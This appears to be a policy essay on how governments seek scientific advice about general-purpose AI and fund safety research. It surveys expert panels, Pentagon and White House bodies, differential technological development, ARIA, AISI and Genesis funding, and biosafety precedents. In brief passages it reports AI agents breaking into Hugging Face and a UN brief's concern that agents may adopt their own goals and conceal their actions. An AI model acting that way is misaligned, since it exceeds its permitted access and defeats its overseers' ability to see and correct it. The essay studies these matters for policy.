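The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has taken over part of OTA's work. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 and has published assessments of generative AI. When GAO makes a formal recommendation to an agency, the agency's head must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done about it. But GAO's technology assessments, like OTA's, usually offer options rather than recommendations, so agencies rarely have to report to Congress on them in this way.

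European parliaments have kept their own offices. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mostly writes short briefings, while the German Bundestag contracts its assessments out to a research institute. In France, deputies and senators lead the studies themselves, after hearing from experts. Their reports may be less independent than OTA's, but these legislators can argue and vote for their own recommendations in parliament.

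### National academies

The US National Academies have advised the government since 1863. An agency or Congress normally pays for a study and agrees a written "statement of task" with the academies, which then appoint a committee of unpaid experts. The academies publish the proposed names for comment and check for conflicts of interest. The committee deliberates in private, and outside reviewers critique its draft. The sponsor has no right to change the conclusions. A member who disagrees can write a dissent, though few do.

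This process gives the academies' reports unusual authority, but it is slow. Congress ordered a study of AI's effects on the workforce in a law enacted in January 2021, and the academies released the study in November 2024. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so the committee had to assess a technology that barely existed when Congress ordered the study.

The academies have published a lot on particular uses of AI but very little on general AI. In June 2026, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page listed work on medicine, transport, schools, electricity demand and the security of AI systems. It listed no study of AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The page is not a complete catalogue, but it would probably have included a major study of that kind.

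One of the listed reports, on AI and biosecurity, shows how quickly a careful finding can become outdated. In March 2025 its committee concluded that existing AI tools could help design simple biological structures such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. They were modelled on a natural virus and are no danger to people, so the committee was not simply wrong. But by that autumn, an official who remembered only "AI cannot design viruses" would have had a misleading picture.

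Britain's Royal Society has a similar record. It published major reports on machine learning in 2017 and on AI's use in scientific research in 2024. Both are useful to a science ministry, but neither assesses what governments should do if AI overtakes human experts across fields.

The academies' caution has a reasonable explanation. Sponsors choose most of the questions, and an agency is more likely to pay for advice on a problem it already has. General AI is also a poor subject for a consensus committee. Experts disagree about whether it is close and even about what the term means, so a committee that insisted on agreement might have very little to say.

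### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 wanted something closer to the international climate reviews, so they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text. They summarise the research, describe where experts disagree and make no policy recommendations.

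This arrangement avoids a negotiation over every sentence, but the report can still go out of date. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced much better results on difficult reasoning tests with a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note saying that the risks might be greater than the report suggested.

The writers responded by publishing shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi, but the United States declined to back it. Most frontier developers are American, so the refusal weakened the report's claim to be a common starting point for governments, though it did not change the findings.

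### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established a second international review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members to three-year terms, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the panel.

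The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its preliminary report within about three months of first meeting in March, after a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts this pace with that of the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six to seven years, and its biodiversity counterpart, whose assessments take three. Governments help choose the questions for those two bodies, review their drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, whereas the AI panel's findings don't need government approval.

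Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that this independence was contentious. His bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of some of the few people with first-hand knowledge of frontier development, but their presence makes strict conflict-of-interest rules more important. The founding resolution left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

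The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This let 40 people from very different fields publish quickly, but readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen doubted a particular finding. Governments would have learned more from a few signed notes of dissent.

The report is more helpful in identifying what remains unknown. The panel could not say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across an economy, or how much AI increases the likelihood of a deliberately caused pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found little evidence about how well they work in practice. Its mandate excludes military AI, so the review with the widest membership does not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

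Like the Bengio report, the preliminary report quickly became dated. It cited a doubling time of four to seven months for AI's time horizon, but by November METR's estimate was under four months. The next annual report is for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs between annual reports. It announced the first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

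Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance, unedited version. Accepting less scrutiny to publish sooner was reasonable because governments were already discussing the incident. But a brief about one incident can't establish how common such behaviour is, and officials should give it less weight than a full review.

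### The EU panel and its qualified alert

Unlike the other expert bodies, the EU's scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" under the AI Act. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the Act's most heavily regulated class, models with systemic risk.

The alert must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. The Commission's AI Office then informs a board of representatives from the member states, and the Commission may investigate. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

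The Commission can appoint up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. This requirement is stricter than the UN panel's practice, but it may exclude people who have recently helped build frontier models.

The wording "reason to suspect" lets the panel issue an alert on a reasoned suspicion, without waiting for a consensus review to determine what the evidence has established, which may take years. The immediate result of an alert is a closer look at one model. A false alarm would take up some Commission staff time and cause the developer some inconvenience, a small burden if the panel uses the power sparingly.

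Still, the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the experts may have little evidence for one. Unless the Commission shares confidential material with them, they depend largely on published research and what they can learn by using the model. They would therefore struggle to issue an alert about a model that a company uses only internally.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

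Some advice comes from officials who will have to carry it out. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is the clearest American example for general AI. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defence act to require the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025).

The law names 13 officials as members. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. The others are the second-in-command of each military service and of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The law reserves no seat for an independent scientist. It also omits the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons, though the secretary of defence can add people from other parts of the department.

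Congress gave the committee six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
2. Analyse where AI models and related technologies are heading, and which of them could enable AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect operations, training and commanders.
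5. Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, with measurable goals, resource needs and ways for people to override AI.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

This is a demanding list for people with other full-time jobs. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. The committee is only required to meet once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. They think busy members may delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the difficult disagreements for later.

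As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either, so the lack of public evidence proves little. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans.

The members' big advantage over a panel of professors is that they can order the armed forces to follow the policy they write. The main risk is that they will judge their own programmes leniently. Congress partly addressed this by requiring the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report, but the most important assessments of adversaries will probably be in a classified annex.

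The steering committee's mandate lasts until 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report is due, but the law requires no further report in that time. Congress required more reporting on another Pentagon team. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes that team's job, which is to write a framework for assessing the department's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of each of the team's main milestones. The same requirement would help the steering committee, because its forecast of AI's development could need several revisions before the end of 2027.

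### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a broader remit and a shorter deadline. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and had 120 days from then to report, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, is a vice chair of the Force and, by law, a member of the Pentagon committee, so the two bodies could easily share work.

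The Force will examine risks to sectors including finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter also proposes studying whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would address one of the largest gaps in what the US government learns from developers.

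The Force's leaders are officials and political appointees, so it is asking others for scientific advice. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers. Gold lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models.

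The Force's instructions limit what it is likely to recommend. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, it must report on the possible consequences of excessive regulation, and officials said it would defer to industry as the main manager of risk. Clayton, who leads the Force, argued that "the risk of not being first is high". The venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs the science council and takes part in the Force as an outsider, so the council is not fully separate from the body it advises.

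The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026)), and accounts of its charter mention no duty to publish its findings. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Trump could ignore or dissolve it, as he could any presidential task force. But a body so close to him may get a decision within days, which the National Academies almost never can. The Force is already involved in carrying out the September accord with AI companies, whose representatives met officials in December to discuss deadlines (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)).

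### Whether to wait for the evidence

All these bodies face the risk that good evidence will arrive too late to act on. Bengio's report and the UN panel call this the evidence dilemma, which is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. At METR's latest doubling time, AI models' time horizon grows about 1.8-fold during a three-month review and about tenfold during a year-long one.

The case for waiting is serious. A government that acts on weak evidence may restrict useful technology or guard against the wrong danger, as the British motor-car commission might have done by concentrating on dust. It may also choose a remedy that does not work, since the UN panel found so little evidence about existing ones. False alarms also make later warnings easier to dismiss. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguishes what scientists know from what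 they can plausibly extrapolate, and says that anyone can answer loud warnings by shouting just as loudly.

The case against waiting for more evidence is that some consequences of delay, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, are permanent. The companies with the best evidence may also have little reason to produce or share more of it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that industries such as tobacco used demands for stronger proof to delay regulation. They want governments to start with rules that generate evidence, such as documentation and reporting requirements.

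A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a precaution costs C, the danger is real with probability p, and a review would settle the question. If the government waits, it pays for the precaution only if the danger is real, but it then also suffers some harm D during the delay. Acting now costs C, and waiting costs p(C + D) on average, so waiting is better only if

D < C(1 − p) / p

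Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Waiting has the lower expected cost if the harm during the delay would be less than £90 million. If the government could cancel the precaution after a reassuring review and recover £8 million, that threshold falls to £18 million. This supports Collingridge's preference for reversible choices, because a government can justify a precaution on much weaker evidence when it is cheap to undo.

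The calculation assumes that the precaution works and that the review is conclusive. Both assumptions are optimistic for general-purpose AI. A government that expects an inconclusive review has less reason to wait for it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which evidence justifies which action. An academy study is a good basis for an expensive policy that would be hard to reverse, such as redesigning professional training around AI. It is poorly suited to deciding whether officials should inspect a model next month, for which the EU's qualified alert is much better. Using the alert this way also addresses the main worry about haste, because an inspection produces the evidence a cautious government wants before taking more drastic action.

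Short updates let a standing panel advise governments faster, but they need a recipient who has to respond. No government had to do anything with the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Parliaments could require a minister to reply publicly within, say, 30 days and explain any decision not to act, which would not give scientists any power over policy.

National academies can also work faster when they have experts ready. In March 2020 the US National Academies formed a standing committee on emerging infectious diseases at the government's request, and it answered some of the White House's questions about COVID-19 within days. In short letters, the committee described what the evidence suggested and how weak that evidence was. A standing committee on general-purpose AI could do the same if an agency paid for it before an emergency and its members could see developers' confidential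 evidence.

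## Public research funding and the conditions attached to it

Scientific advisers can only summarise research that someone has paid for. Bengio's report and the UN panel both found large gaps in the evidence on general-purpose AI, and a government can help fill them by choosing what its research agencies fund. It can also require anyone who takes the money to follow safety rules.

### The case for funding protection first

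A vaccine that is ready before an outbreak saves more lives than the same vaccine a year later. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this idea into a general policy he called differential technological development. Governments often can't stop a dangerous technology, but they may be able to get protective technologies developed first.

Suppose a dangerous AI capability arrives in month C and an adequate defence in month D. The public is exposed for D − C months. A research project that brings the defence forward by a months and the capability forward by b months shortens that period only if

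a > b

Work on patching hospital software faster has almost no effect on b, while work on improving models' reasoning may speed up both. Nobody can measure either number in advance.

Public money suits protective research because companies earn little from defences that also protect competitors and non-customers. Companies can sell more capable models, and they already spend so much on capability that a public grant for it would add very little.

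The usual objection is that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Five years later, OpenAI used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race in AI.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to separate safety research from general performance improvements through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it funded jointly with philanthropists. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. The programme refused proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. This rule excludes the obvious cases, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would still make it both safer and easier to sell.

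### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is spending £59 million on its *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme began in mid-2024 with the aim of letting AI run safety-critical systems, such as an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees.

The original plan relied on a "gatekeeper". Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and provide a certificate showing that the proposal met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the certificate before the proposal was used. The method works because checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

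ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and paid for up to five teams to prepare full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the teams. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help.

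The £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the programme also changed because international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks the results.

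The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had already shown that this can work. It funded formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including when it ran on a helicopter. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers needed about 20 person-years to prove roughly 8,700 lines of code correct, which is why few companies copied them. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

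A proof only shows that the software meets its specification. If the engineers leave a hazard out of the specification, the system can still be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Ammann accepts that more of the risk will come from the specifications, and ARIA is funding ways for people to write and audit them.

ARIA deserves credit for cancelling a competition that its director no longer believed in. But the episode shows how quickly a public funder can misjudge what companies will do anyway. The new tools raise the a and b problem again, because ARIA will release them free and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train their next models on them. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to know whether its software will reach the power stations and water systems that need it.

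### The Alignment Project

AISI, best known for testing models, also funds outside research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. One medium-sized government programme could therefore make a visible difference to the field.

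The fund had grown to £27 million by the time AISI announced the first grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their proposals and funded 60, at an average of £450,000 each.

The projects are deliberately varied. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI agents, including whether a system should deliberately forget some of what it learns. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. Most of this work is too new to have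 produced results.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed. Company money lets AISI fund more researchers, but those researchers may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses a sponsor. This risk would be smaller if the government paid for the projects most likely to criticise the sponsors.

AISI initially promised a second round in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Gaps like this harm a young field because a university has little reason to hire a specialist or admit doctoral students for several years on the basis of one funding round.

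### DARPA and the Genesis Mission

DARPA announced in 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on new AI research, some of it on reliability. One programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as subtly altered images, and released free testing software. Newer DARPA programmes look for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and train specialists to attack the AI used on battlefields. This work is useful, but DARPA chooses it for the armed forces, whose main concern is whether their own systems will work under attack.

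Most new American funding is for using AI in science. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, with the Energy Department in charge. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, puts all American research and development, public and private, at $1 trillion a year and wants to double its productivity and impact within a decade. Neither has an agreed measure, so Congress may find it hard to tell in 2035 whether he succeeded.

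The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals and funded 297 projects in the first year, mostly with small nine-month grants. The latest awards gave 12 larger projects a total of $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). These projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a much bigger database of RNA structures and chips for use in space. The department's spending for the year came to $434 million, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*.

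Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators have proposed capping funding for Genesis work at about $468 million. In an interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

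Genesis may well produce valuable science, some of which could help with defence, for example by speeding up drug development. But its goal is faster discovery, and it has no comparable target for making AI safer. Even 2% of the agencies' $5 billion would be $100 million, more than Safeguarded AI's whole budget.

### Computing for academics

A university researcher who wants to study how large models work needs far more computing power than a normal grant will buy. Unless public funders provide it, most of the people who can check frontier companies' scientific claims will work for such companies.

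The NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers computing, data and models. An official task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The pilot has been much smaller and has relied on contributions from more than 25 private partners. It served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the permanent version. A bill to establish the resource in law was still pending then (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*).

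The NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. It will pay mainly for co-ordination and training, and expects states, universities, charities and companies to provide much of the computing.

The EU is spending more. It already has 19 "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and in July it invited bids for up to seven much larger "AI Gigafactories". EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, with operations starting within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Public funding could reach €10 billion, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), but much of that depends on an EU budget that begins in 2028.

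A separate EU scheme for science, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), started with a pilot of €107 million (EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* reported concern that the EU's grant procedures were too slow and that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate reported by METR, it will double more than six times during a two-year delay. A research question chosen at the beginning may no longer matter when the money arrives.

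The newest European project, the European Future AI Initiative, is an attempt to move faster. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the non-profit laboratory on 2 December 2026, and it is due to open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). It will work on models of the physical world, new ways of training AI and tools for scientists. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. This includes €800 million over five years from private partners, some of it in computing time and engineering help rather than cash.

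The seven governments are considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. That is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously, while xAI had roughly 200,000 in a single cluster in 2025. The allocation would support serious academic research and a good deal of safety work, but it would not be enough to train a competitor to the leading models.

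Academics can use a public supercomputer to study the inner workings of an open-weight model, but they still need the developer's permission to study those of a closed model.

### Technology for verifying agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI training, each would want to inspect the other's data centres but keep foreign inspectors from seeing its own models. Some of the technology needed to do both does not yet exist in usable form, and companies have little commercial reason to develop it.

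The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one possible method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. An inspector would then need to rerun only a few short stretches of their choosing on trusted computers and check that the results matched the fingerprints. But the method fails if a country hides chips from the inspectors, and it needs hardware that the country being inspected can't secretly alter.

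The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to set up a consortium to build and test such tools. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions with charitable money and co-ordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. DARPA and the NSF would fund longer-term research. The institute made these proposals in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for ways to control the pace of AI research.

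Secure hardware for verifying AI agreements is one of the best candidates for early public funding. Negotiators can't sign a credible agreement until they have some way to check compliance, and the hardware takes years to develop. Some of the work would be useful even without a treaty, since tamper-resistant chips make models harder to steal. The main risk is that an authoritarian government could use hardware that transmits data about its owner's activity to monitor its own researchers.

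### State-run AGI projects

A government could go much further and build the most advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would probably do much of the work. Congress has not created the programme.

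Supporters of a single project can point to security, since RAND has found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models without government help. The project would also end the race among American companies, and officials would no longer have to ask a developer what its models could do.

But a government project to build advanced AI could make the international race worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not wait while the United States built a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the project. The commission's critics also noted that it offered little evidence of a similar Chinese programme. The government would also have to judge whether its own model was safe, at a time when any delay might look like helping China.

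In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it is a good idea. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing used in training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping, so that leaders had time to react.

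Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve new training runs. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, follow foreign progress, develop technology to verify compliance with a treaty, and decide how much of the project's research AI could do.

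For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time for critical messages from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster warnings would help, but the hardest part of her plan is political. Leaders who had spent tens of billions of dollars to beat a rival would have to stop on the advice of a board, and Congress might be reluctant to give a board that power.

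European proposals usually take CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. CFG, a Brussels think tank, proposes spending €35 billion over three years on a "CERN for AI", whose main mission would be to make AI trustworthy by trying several technical approaches at once. Two European research associations have asked for €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business. CFG's *The RAISE trilemma* argues that RAISE can't do the job of a "CERN for AI" because a network of existing laboratories is not set up to advance the capabilities of general-purpose AI.

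CERN is an imperfect model for a public AI laboratory. It had no commercial rivals when European governments founded it in 1954, and it could publish its results without much danger. A laboratory that advances frontier AI to make it safer also makes it more capable. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions that would improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It attributes the problems of AI safety mainly to weak enforcement and a lack of political will, and recommends a treaty first and an inspection agency afterwards.

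That objection would be convincing if the technical problems were mostly solved, but AISI's success in breaking models' safeguards shows that they aren't. A treaty could ban unsafe models, but inspectors would still need a reliable way to recognise them. A smaller public laboratory that worked only on recognising unsafe models would provide much of the benefit of a CERN for AI without joining the race to build more capable systems.

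### Recombinant DNA and the power of a grant

Most grant conditions are about money and progress. For example, AISI's Challenge Fund pays researchers up to £200,000 in monthly instalments after the work is done, and only if they report on their milestones (AISI's *Grants*). Funders can also use grants to make research safer, and the best-known example is in biology.

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and they largely did.

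About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to restart the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to set up biosafety committees, and researchers who broke the rules could lose funding. Two years later, NIH extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took its money for such research, including projects NIH did not fund.

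NIH enforced the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted recombinant genes into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost federal grants as a result.

The guidelines did not bind companies. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for all laboratories in the city. Experiments showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared, so NIH steadily relaxed its requirements.

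The research continued, the biotechnology industry grew, and no known epidemic resulted. The guidelines don't deserve all the credit for that, since the original danger was probably small. Their clearest achievement was to give cautious scientists a way to resume work under rules that officials could loosen as they learned more, an approach consistent with Collingridge's views.

### The 2014 pause on pathogen research

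The US government used its funding more bluntly in October 2014, when the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers with other sources of money to stop such experiments voluntarily. Scientists had earlier altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and federal laboratories had just had several accidents involving anthrax, flu and forgotten vials of smallpox.

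The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later allowed ten to continue, some because they were useful for public health. Over the next three years, the government commissioned a study of more than a thousand pages on the risks and benefits, and an expert board recommended extra review for a small class of experiments. In December 2017, the health department introduced such a review and lifted the pause.

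The pause worked quickly, needed no new law, and allowed time for a proper study. But the new review depended on officials at the funding agency to recognise risky proposals and refer them, and they referred only a handful in the first five years. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had not clearly explained which research qualified for review.

Monitoring was also difficult, especially abroad. NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant's conditions required EcoHealth to report promptly if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed. The health department barred the organisation from federal funding for five years in January 2025, long after the experiments.

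Trump ordered another pause on dangerous pathogen research in May 2025. Under his order, violators could lose eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years. He also told officials to find a way to govern research that the government does not fund, which was still a gap in oversight half a century after Asilomar.

### Whether grant conditions can reach frontier AI

Funding conditions work best when researchers can't easily do without the money. When NIH wrote its guidelines, the federal government paid for about half of all American research and development. By 2022 the federal share had fallen to about 18%, and it is far smaller in frontier AI.

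Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet at least $175 billion and Meta at least $115 billion. Most of that combined $490 billion is for data centres and the chips inside them. The table compares that total with public programmes, using approximate exchange rates.

| Programme or proposal | Amount | Share of the three companies' planned spending for 2026 |
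|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, including private donations | £27 million | 0.007% |
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | £59 million | 0.02% |
| Energy Department's first year of Genesis | $434 million | 0.09% |
| All agencies' commitments to Genesis | $5 billion | 1% |
| EU AI Gigafactories, maximum public funding | €10 billion | 2.4% |
| CFG's proposed CERN for AI, three years | €35 billion | 8% |

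The comparison is rough, because the companies also use their data centres to serve customers. But most of the public sums cover several years, so the annual gap is wider than the table shows. Even the original Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s (somewhat over $30 billion in today's money), would be a small part of Amazon's budget.

A company in that position can refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a Pentagon demand to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, although it had a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic considered that condition unsafe, but a less careful company could refuse a safety condition in the same way. Public researchers, by contrast, increasingly depend on the companies, which provide computing for NAIRR, models for Genesis and grants for the Alignment Project.

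Funding conditions would still cover some important work. Many AI tools for designing proteins and viruses come from universities and non-profit institutes that take public money, and a funder could require a safety review before anyone publishes such a model. The terms for using NAIRR or a European supercomputer could ban dangerous experiments and require users to report incidents. NIH's institution-wide rule would be particularly useful because a laboratory could not avoid the conditions by running its riskiest project on donated computing.

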